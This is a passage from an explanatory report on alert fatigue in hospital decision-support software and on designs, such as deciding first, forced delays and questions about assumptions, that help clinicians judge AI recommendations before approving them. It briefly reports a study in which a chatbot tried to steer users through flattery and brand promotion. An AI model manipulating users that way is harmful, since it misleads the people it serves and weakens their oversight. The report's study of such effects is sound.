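If doctors matched probabilities, they would heed 1.8% of the sensitive check's flags and 12% of the strict check's. The sensitive check would then prevent about two errors a month, and the strict check about nine. Both figures are far below those in the table, but the strict check would still be much better.

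Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, who handled alarms alongside other tasks. The alarms' precision ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check the alarms, most of those whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less ignored many of them. This effect was much smaller when participants could look at the underlying data, even though looking took time away from another task. Making the check more laborious didn't change this result, but adding another task did.

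A designer can reduce the cry-wolf effect without changing the threshold by showing the evidence in the flag. A doctor can judge "Weight 33 kg today, 14.6 kg eight weeks ago" in a few seconds, but if the flag reads "Dose may be too high", she has to search the record or guess. Showing the evidence may help less on a busy ward, where other work competes for the doctor's attention.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms with misses. They had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Each student completed 80 trials, 40 of which contained a failure. One automated aid announced every failure but also raised 32 false alarms. Another raised no false alarms but announced only eight failures, so both aids were right in 60% of the trials. Other students had a perfect aid or none.

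| Aid | Time to respond to a failure | Ability to detect failures (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

The aid with many false alarms made students slower and less accurate than having no aid at all. They still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, so they weren't simply ignoring it. Dixon and colleagues think the students were slow because they rechecked the gauge before responding. These students also tracked the target less well than those with the perfect aid, even while their aid was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge at those times. The false alarms seem to have made them distrust the aid even when it was silent.

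The experiment is weaker evidence that misses do little harm. The researchers told students which kind of error their aid would make, so those with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge and caught about 95% of the failures it missed. A doctor can't recheck every order that the software doesn't flag. The aid prone to false alarms was also much more precise than the hospital's software, with 40 of its 72 alarms (56%) correct.

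False alarms can also contribute to accidents. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, note that investigators have partly attributed some aircraft collisions to the cry-wolf effect.

### How clinicians respond to more alerts

Hospital studies agree that clinicians override most alerts, but they disagree about whether the number of alerts is the reason. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

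Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them, with acceptance 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

If the 30% reduction is causal and applies to every added reminder, adding reminders eventually lowers the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician who gets one reminder per visit accepts 40% of them, or 0.40 per visit. With two per visit, she would accept 28%, or 0.56 per visit. With three, she would accept 0.59 per visit, and with four, only 0.55. But the study compared clinicians without changing anyone's reminders, so those who got more may have differed in other ways.

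In the same study, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit this explanation. Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, but other studies they cite found fewer overrides after hospitals removed irrelevant alerts.

The evidence that alerts lose their effect over time is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance, but in an earlier study they cite, response to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly.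 Acceptance of these warnings stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. Patient-specific alerts may hold attention better than generic ones, although this study did not compare the two.

A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cites a study of nurses in British hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses rated their own vigilance at a single point in time, so the study can't show that the alerts caused the difference. For example, nurses on wards with sicker patients may get more alerts and also be more tired.

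Another 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff exhausted by earlier experience with the alarms switched them off, so the alarms could no longer prevent errors.

None of these studies supports the assumption that doctors would heed 80% of flags when seven in eight are false. In *Control systems*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive assumes that an operator in a well-designed industrial plant will fail to respond correctly about one time in ten. That would make 80% a cautious estimate, but the Executive's figure is meant for planning in plants with few, carefully chosen alarms, so a hospital should expect a lower response rate. The strict check still has the advantage because doctors would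 only have to heed its flags 1.29 times as often, and most of the evidence points in that direction.

### When an override is correct

Ancker and colleagues cite override rates of 49% to 96% in earlier research. A doctor who judges every flag perfectly will still override all the false ones, so such figures do not prove alert fatigue, although people often quote them as if they did. That doctor would override 98% of flags from the sensitive check and 88% from the strict one. A 90% override rate on the sensitive check would be a bad sign, because doctors would be changing about 508 orders a month, at most 90 of which were wrong.

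To measure mistaken overrides, someone has to decide which flags were right, usually by reviewing a sample of patients' records. In this example, the hospital could review 100 overridden flags from the strict check. If doctors had paid attention to 80% of the flags and corrected only the wrong orders, about three of the 100 would be for wrong orders. If they had dismissed every flag without reading it, about 12 would be. The overall override rate would differ much less in relative terms, at 90% in the first case and 100% in the second.

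The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts can help with this review. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports on an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or about 60%. In 650 of these overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or discuss it with the patient. All three are sensible, and one high reading may well not justify a change of medicine. But users had to pick a reason from a list, and some may have chosen whichever let them continue. The software could check whether anyone measured the blood pressure again within, say, two weeks, and remind the doctor if not.

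*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, also from 2026, warns against assuming that overrides mean fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. It recommends that managers also track how many alerts each role receives, whether staff can act on them, how fast they respond, why they override and what happens to the patients. Response time is easy to record, and if most doctors close a flag in under a second, they can't have read the two weights in it, whatever the override rate.

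A low override rate doesn't prove that an alert works, because people may accept a warning just to move on faster, even when the original order was right. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, but the figures don't show which group was right more often.

### Reducing the number of flags

The most direct remedy is to remove flags that rarely help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, describes a large academic hospital whose doctors received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the hospital withdrew and redesigned the system, the number of alerts fell by 75%. If the new system kept every significant alert, precision rose from 8% to about 32%, but a redesign on this scale could easily have lost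 some useful alerts too.

Some false flags come from a faulty rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a suicide-risk alert that appeared for any patient with depression on their list of conditions, whatever the reason for admission. Another alert prompted doctors to verify a patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished listing them. Correcting the diagnosis field or the timing removes false flags without raising the threshold or losing hits, so it makes sense to look for such faults first.

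Filtering by context removes flags that are correct but give information the doctor already has. In Ancker's study, about a quarter of each clinician's reminders and almost a third of the drug warnings were repeats for the same patient in the same year. If a doctor has already explained why a patient needs two interacting drugs, the software can save the explanation and withhold the flag until the dose, another medicine or a relevant test result changes.

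*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) applies the same idea to allergy alerts, where override rates can exceed 90%. If the record shows that a patient has tolerated a drug, an allergy alert for that drug is probably false. A nurse's record of giving the drug is better evidence of tolerance than a signed prescription, which doesn't prove that the patient took it.

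In the painkiller study, clinicians overrode 882 warnings, 845 of them for patients who had taken this kind of painkiller before. If the hospital showed warnings only for patients who had not, the total would fall from 2,361 to 949, and the share clinicians accepted would rise from 63% to 96%. But the filter would also remove 567 warnings that clinicians accepted. Previous use without trouble is some reassurance, but many patients take these drugs for years before developing bleeding or kidney damage. The hospital could show doctors a passive notice for previous users and keep the interruption for new users.

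Grouping combines flags that have the same cause. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, a guide for plant engineers, gives the example of a failed pump that sets off separate alarms for the pump, the low flow and the pressure. In the hospital, one weight in the wrong unit could raise a dose flag for each of a child's five medicines. A single question about the weight takes less time and points the doctor to the actual mistake. One doctor in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much time keeping track of them.

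Grouping can also hide information. Citigroup's software put 711 warnings in one window that showed only the first 18. Software should therefore group flags by cause, put the most serious consequence first and let the user respond to each group separately.

Severity tiers let a designer use a low threshold without interrupting doctors more often. If the strict and sensitive checks are the same test with two thresholds, the hospital can use a soft stop for the 570 strongest flags and a passive notice for the other 4,515. Doctors will probably overlook most of the notices, but they still have a chance to see the 20 errors that the strict check misses.

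Schliemann-Haug (2024), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, a report for the ship inspection company Lloyd's Register, argues that designers can't rank an alarm without establishing what happens if nobody acts and how long the user has. Ships adopted priority categories without this work, which leaves the ranking largely to opinion. A flag for a dose that could stop a child's breathing in an hour should rank above one for an interaction that could cause kidney damage in a year, even if both are labelled "severe".

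Machine learning can also suppress flags by predicting which ones a particular doctor will dismiss. This removes many flags with little manual work, but the model learns from what the doctor did, which may have been wrong. If she habitually dismisses correct warnings about kidney function, the model will learn to hide them from her. It is safer to train the model on flags that reviewers have judged right or wrong.

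The evidence for most of these remedies is thin. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, tiered alerts, required reasons for overrides and machine-learned alert suppression have each proved feasible in single-site studies. Feasibility doesn't establish that fewer patients came to harm.

### Limits from industrial control rooms

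Chemical plants and power stations faced this problem earlier, because digital control systems made it almost free to add an alarm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, before which staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. In 1999, EEMUA, an association of equipment users, published a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation followed in 2009 with a standard, ISA-18.2, which became a basis for the international standard IEC 62682. The international standard sets requirements, while EEMUA 191 is only guidance (Institution of Chemical Engineers [IChemE], 2021).

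IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their limits into categories of performance:

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | Over 5% |

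An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. The target average is six alarms an hour, or 144 a day. The standards also recommend that about 80% of alarms be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

Real plants have often far exceeded these limits. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives daily averages of 1,200 alarms in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Peaks ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes. The limits are targets based on what an operator can handle, not on ordinary practice.

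The limit of one alarm per ten minutes allows an operator time to assess the problem, act and see the plant recover. A doctor may need only 30 seconds to check a dose, so a hospital shouldn't copy the number without adjusting it. EEMUA 191 has a formula that is easier to transfer. The share of a person's time that alarms take up is their average rate multiplied by the average time each one takes:

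W = R × T

If one alarm arrives per minute and each takes 30 seconds to handle, alarms use half the operator's time. A hospital could start by deciding what share of its doctors' time it is willing to spend on flags. If it chooses 2%, or 72 seconds an hour, and each flag takes 30 seconds, a doctor can handle an average of 2.4 flags an hour.

This limit applies to all the flags together. For 100 doctors who each work 160 hours a month, the sensitive check's 5,085 flags amount to about 0.3 per doctor per hour. Twenty such checks would raise 6.4 an hour and take up over 5% of each doctor's time, while 20 strict checks would raise 0.7 an hour. Hospitals often approve checks one at a time, so each can look acceptable while the total becomes unmanageable.

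Flags can also be useless even when their rate is low enough. The sensitive check is well within the limit, but only 1.8% of its flags are correct. Averages can hide peaks, too. *Facts at your Fingertips* describes a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, below its action limit of 18, but still had long periods of unacceptable performance. A hospital should look at the busiest hour of a shift and at the doctor who receives the most flags.

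During busy periods, the software can stay within the limit by showing lower-priority flags as passive notices, while letting every high-priority flag through. It shouldn't drop flags just because they arrive after the limit is reached, since the next one might be the most serious of the day. If high-priority flags alone exceed the limit, the hospital has to correct its rules or add staff.

### When removing a flag lets harm through

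Replacing the sensitive check with the strict one lets 20 more wrong orders a month through without a flag. If doctors' attention doesn't improve, this makes patients less safe. If doctors heeded 20% of flags before the change and 25% afterwards, the hospital would prevent 17.5 errors a month instead of 18, despite almost 90% fewer flags.

The sensitive check can also be the better choice if the errors that only it detects are unusually harmful. Under the original assumptions, it prevents 14 of the errors that both checks detect and 4 that only it detects. If every error causes a loss of 100 staff-hours, the strict check is far better. But if the errors that only the sensitive check detects cause an average loss of more than 1,050 staff-hours, the sensitive check is better. A dangerous chemotherapy dose could easily cause a loss that large. The hospital should therefore set thresholds separately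 for different medicines, and accept more false flags for those where an error could kill a patient.

A record of false flags is also weak evidence against a rule for a rare disaster. If a rule has raised 300 flags and none was right, its true precision could still plausibly be as high as 1%, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of cases. A one-minute soft stop that doctors heed 20% of the time is worth the time it takes at a precision of about 0.08%. The hospital would need about 3,600 false flags in a row before it could conclude that the precision was lower than that. A rule that fires only 300 times a year adds little to fatigue, so hospitals should review the rules that fire most often first. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends this for industrial plants, where engineers call the most frequent alarms "bad actors".

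Before removing a rule, the hospital can test the change on the past year's flags, as the IChemE Safety Centre suggests. This shows how many flags would disappear and which real errors would go unflagged. It can't show whether doctors would pay more attention to the remaining flags, so the hospital has to measure that after the change.

Someone also has to be answerable for the decision. IEC 62682, which Schliemann-Haug reproduces in part, requires authorization for adding or removing an alarm and for changing its threshold or priority. Its target for unauthorized suppression is zero. Operators can temporarily "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which the system later restores automatically. In a hospital, a committee of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and software staff could authorize changes, with a named senior clinician responsible for each rule. The committee should record the errors it expects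 to miss, its reasons for accepting them, and a date for reviewing the decision.

The same committee should be accountable for keeping a bad rule. Schliemann-Haug found that adding an alarm on a ship is cheaper and easier than determining whether it improves safety, and that no regulator requires anyone to justify the number of alarms. People who remove a flag can expect to be blamed if a patient is later harmed, but those who leave thousands of false flags in place are rarely blamed, because the harm is recorded as a doctor's override. If a doctor dismisses a correct flag after 50 false ones from the same rule, investigators should examine who approved the rule and when they last reviewed its precision, as well as what the doctor did.

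## Getting reviewers to judge a recommendation before they approve it

Flags catch only some wrong recommendations, so the user has to catch the rest by judging the case herself. Suppose that software reads a feverish child's record and recommends treating the illness as a virus and sending the child home. The doctor can examine the child and consider what else could cause the fever before she clicks "Approve", or she can just click. The log entry is the same either way, so the hospital can't tell from its records whether anyone judged the case.

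### How advice displaces judgement

Even a doctor who means to judge the case has already read the word "virus", which can act as an anchor and pull her judgement towards that diagnosis. She may look for signs that fit a virus and stop once she has found some.

The mammogram study by Dratsch and others shows how strongly suggestions can sway reviewers. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

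The higher figures include the help of a correct suggestion, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. A tool that is wrong 12 times in 40 is also much worse than a hospital should accept. But other evidence suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, whose diagnoses were significantly less accurate with wrong AI support than with no AI support.

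### Three ways to make people think first

Cognitive forcing is older than AI advice. Doctors have used checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and instructions to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis, but these don't always work. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested one such tool on doctors in a randomized trial without AI and found that it did not reduce their errors.

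Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known experiment on cognitive forcing with AI advice. Participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal, then chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. They made each choice from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrates.

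Some participants had no AI. Others saw its recommendation immediately, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. One version also showed the AI's confidence level when it was uncertain. The other three designs used forcing. In one, participants decided alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds while, according to the screen, the AI processed the image. In the third, they saw the recommendation only if they clicked a button.

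The researchers recruited 260 people online and analysed data from 199. They excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who saw only designs that the paper doesn't cover. Each person answered 12 scored questions with each of two designs, and the AI was wrong on three of each 12.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
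| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the advice was wrong. But people with no AI still did far better on the questions where the AI was wrong, so forcing removed less than half of the harm from bad advice. The results were weaker for the full decision, which included the replacement. Correct answers rose from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong, but the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% could have been due to chance.

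### What forcing costs when the advice is right

Across all the questions, forcing made no significant difference. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it may have done some harm when the AI was right. A rough calculation from rounded averages puts accuracy on the questions where the AI was right at about 72% for people with immediate advice and about 67% for people in the forcing designs. The true loss could be smaller or zero.

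If the loss is real, the value of forcing depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. Forcing adds 19 percentage points of accuracy when the advice is wrong and takes away five when it is right. The two balance when

19 × e = 5 × (1 − e)

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong. This gives an e of about 21%. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, just above the balance point. Software that is wrong 5% of the time gives 50 wrong recommendations in every 1,000. Forcing would add about 10 correct decisions among those 50 but lose about 48 among the other 950. It would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did about five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, and that is before counting the user's time.

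A designer can improve the balance by using forcing designs only on cases where the software is likely to be wrong. In the invented test of a model's confidence, 28% of answers with confidence below 70% were wrong, which is above the balance point, compared with only 12% of answers with confidence between 70% and 90%. Buçinca and colleagues also recommend using the most effective forcing designs on only a small share of cases, chosen by how much the designs are likely to improve the final decision.

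People also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized study in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Making users more sceptical in general could make this problem worse.

### Choosing between deciding first, waiting and asking

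Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among their three forcing designs, so a designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

Deciding first is the most demanding option, because the doctor has to reach a diagnosis before she gets any help. The benefit is that the software's recommendation hasn't influenced her judgement. The software can then compare the two and interrupt her only if they differ. If she enters "possible meningitis" and the software has "virus", the disagreement is a useful flag, but she can continue at once if both diagnoses are "virus".

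Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation can falsely reassure them when the two agree. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI advice about patients more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. If a doctor and the software have both overlooked the same rash, deciding first makes the doctor more confident in the mistake.

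People who commit to an answer first may still abandon it when the software disagrees. Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings* cites a 2025 study of mental health decisions in primary care, in which doctors switched to the AI's recommendation in nearly two-thirds of the cases where it conflicted with their first judgement. It also cites a review reporting that up to 30% of doctors under time pressure abandoned a correct diagnosis after a wrong AI suggestion. The article uses these figures to argue against compulsory AI, but doctors in the 2025 study were presumably often right to switch. To judge a decide-first design, a hospital needs to count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

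*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* used a similar procedure. Doctors diagnosed real cases of rare blood disease, saw a language model's answer, and then diagnosed the cases again. When the model's response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. The odds ratio for this was 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868, which is good evidence that the effect exists but almost no evidence of how large it is.

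A forced delay is simpler to build. It is meant to give people time to form their own hypothesis, which they then compare with the recommendation. But nothing makes them do so, and a doctor with six other patients will probably spend the time on one of them. The delay is also as long for easy cases as for hard ones. At 100 recommendations a day, a 30-second delay adds up to 50 minutes.

Showing a recommendation last can give people time to think first without a timer, but this helps only if the recommendation then adds something useful. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support on written medical emergencies, giving participants the facts one by one and then the recommendation. Many had already made a first decision by then, so the recommendation often worked as a forcing step. But participants who received a summary and a recommendation did not decide significantly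 better than those who received only the summary, and the summary was no better than having no AI support.

Asking for advice takes the least effort, since the doctor can skip it when the case is clear. But she may start clicking the button by reflex as soon as the record opens, which makes the design the same as immediate advice with an extra click. If she rarely clicks it, she loses the software's help when she is wrong but feels sure. A designer could have the software show its recommendation unprompted when it differs from what she has entered and a mistake would be serious.

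### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people disliked the designs that protected them best. This conclusion rests mainly on correlations showing that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. On a five-point scale, people's average rating of their wish to use the system was 3.78 with immediate advice and 3.62 with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64. Mild dislike in a 15-minute task that paid $2.50 may also be a poor guide to how a doctor will feel in her third month of using such a system.

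Users might accept friction more readily where mistakes matter. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher, Riva, who expects professionals in healthcare and law to tolerate more friction than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems. This is an opinion, and the doctors who got round hard stops by entering false data are a reason to doubt it.

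The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the half who enjoyed it more, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. In the other half, it fell from 50% to 37%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

The evidence for a wider gap is fairly weak. Reductions of 20 and 13 points are not very different, and one can be statistically significant and the other not even if the groups don't really differ. Both groups found the right ingredient much more often with forcing (29% rather than 8% in one group, and 26% rather than 9% in the other). The full decision was the only measure on which the improvement was clearly concentrated among people who liked to think. They were also the group that trusted and liked forcing less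 than immediate advice.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats need for cognition as one trait that software could use to adapt its support to each person. A hospital would have difficulty doing this fairly, because it would have to give its doctors a personality test and then subject some of them to more friction than others. Adapting support to the case raises fewer objections, because everyone gets the same treatment for the same kind of decision.

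### Explanations that make checking cheap

An explanation could help the doctor judge the recommendation, but it often does not. Participants in the immediate-advice designs had explanations and still followed 64% of the wrong recommendations. People may treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent without examining its content. In the study of rare blood diseases, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased responses.

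In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five studies with a total of 731 participants, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

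In the first study, half the participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could spot the mistake by tracing it. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, which measured 50 by 50 squares. In a small maze, checking the path was about as hard as solving the maze, but in a large one it was much easier.

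In the second study, people got the same path in words, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They overrelied more than those who saw the highlighted path. An exploratory analysis found no difference in overreliance between people given the written path and people given no explanation. In the third study, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, and overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. In the fourth, people overrelied less when correct answers paid more, whereas the bonus in Beck's trial made no difference.

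These explanations always revealed the error, but explanations in real software may not. A language model can justify a wrong diagnosis with a plausible paragraph that contains no obvious error. But a designer can often present the evidence so that the doctor can check it quickly. For the fever, the software could list the findings it used and link each to its original entry, so that she notices if it took "no rash" from last week's visit.

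A partial explanation is meant to make the user think by leaving something out. The software might give the first steps of its reasoning and have the user work out the rest. De Jong and others tested this in two studies in 2025. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than complete solutions did. Vasconcelos's account predicts this, because every missing step makes the answer harder to check. Partial explanations make more sense in training, where the user is there to learn the work, than when a patient is waiting and the doctor should get the complete evidence.

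### Questions, assumptions and reasons for doubt

The software can also ask the user a question about the recommendation, but this works only if the user can't answer well without thinking about the case. Users can answer "Have you reviewed this recommendation?" without thinking, just as they can with "Are you sure?" A question like "Which finding best rules out meningitis?" is harder to answer without looking at the child's record.

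Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question with 214 people doing writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews. An AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth was given no questions.

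The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two kinds of question gave no additional benefit and may have been worse. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, however, so a designer who relied on users' preferences would have chosen the less effective kind.

The assumptions question probably works better because it points to something the user can check. If a plan assumes that all the reviews are about the same product, the user can glance at them to see whether that's true. Imagining a different step takes thought but may never lead the user back to the evidence. This explanation is only a guess, and a result from writing tasks may not apply to diagnosis.

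Requiring a written answer can also add effort without measurable gain. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. People with no protection followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Those who were warned by a separate program when it detected such an attempt followed 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

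The experiment had only about 30 people in each group, so it can't show that the written response did harm. It does suggest that a specific, timely warning can provide much of the protection against manipulation. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect, with or without forcing. The experiment tested manipulation, not honest errors, so its relevance to a hospital is limited.

Some researchers want a separate program, called a reflection machine, to do the questioning. It makes no recommendation, but asks the doctor about her reasons after she has decided, for example, "You chose a virus. How does the fast heart rate fit?" Cornelissen and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection machines*, built a prototype that produced questions about medical and legal decisions with little knowledge of either field. They showed that such a program can be built, but not that it improves decisions. Ghosh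 and colleagues cite a later classification of questions that such systems could ask. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people judged arguments better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained the answer. This supports asking questions, but the experiment did not test a complete reflection machine.

The software can also show the user possible defeaters. In philosophy, a defeater is a reason to give up a belief that seemed justified. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion. For example, a stiff neck is evidence against a diagnosis of a harmless virus. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a conclusion without supporting another one. If the model was trained only on data from adults, the doctor has no good reason to rely on its advice about a child, although the child may still have a virus.

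The software could show both kinds of defeater next to the recommendation: "This assumes that the child has no rash and has had the usual vaccinations. The model is less accurate under the age of two." Each item gives the doctor something to check. No trial appears to have tested such a display directly. The closest evidence comes from the questions about assumptions in Ghosh's experiment.

A list of defeaters may be incomplete. A designer can include only the ones she thought of, and a model that fails to account for the stiff neck in its diagnosis may also leave it off the list. A doctor who has checked three listed items may then assume that nothing else could be wrong. The software should therefore show which kinds of problem the list covers, just as it should show what a cross-check compared.

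### Results from clinical decisions

Most of the encouraging results on forcing come from tasks involving meals, mazes and writing. Forcing has done less well in a more serious task. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Vejandla and others in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with biased AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias's influence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

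One explanation is that people have little to check when making these decisions. A participant who reconsiders the carbohydrates in a meal can look at the photograph, but a risk of violence is a prediction, and nothing on the screen shows whether it is right. Thinking longer may then just give people better reasons for accepting the recommendation. *Who Does What*, a study of the roles people give to language models, notes that some researchers have found that forcing can increase automation bias.

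Reviewers may judge a case better if the software flags relevant features instead of recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to call medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When a biased system only flagged a feature of the case, such as a risk of violence, and left the action to them, their decisions stayed unbiased.

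This design gives users no recommendation to approve, so they have to judge the case themselves. It won't suit every decision, because a flag alone gives less help to a user who doesn't know what to do. But it adds no steps, and it has worked with clinicians in the kind of decision where forcing failed. Designers should therefore ask whether the software needs to recommend an action at all before they add steps to make people question the recommendation.

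Experience may also protect doctors from wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports on 20 trainee radiologists who judged written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. A higher level of training had a strong protective effect, with an odds ratio of 0.09, but with so few trainees the true effect could be much smaller. Hospitals can't rely on seniority instead of a safeguard, because even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

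### Adding a second reviewer

If one person may approve a wrong recommendation without thinking, a second person could catch it. Suppose that each reviewer misses 20% of wrong recommendations. If their errors are independent, together they miss

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

or 4%. This calculation often appears in arguments for a second signature, but it holds only if the second reviewer is no more likely to miss an error that the first one missed. In general, the pair misses 0.20 × s, where s is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses. If s is 60%, they miss 12%.

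Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose that, of every 100 wrong recommendations, 15 require knowledge that neither reviewer has. Each reviewer misses those 15 and another five through inattention. Even if their lapses of attention are independent, both will miss about 15 errors. The second reviewer therefore catches only about five of the 20 that the first missed, rather than the 16 expected if all their misses were independent. A second reviewer with the same training would also tend to miss the errors in Beck's trial that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

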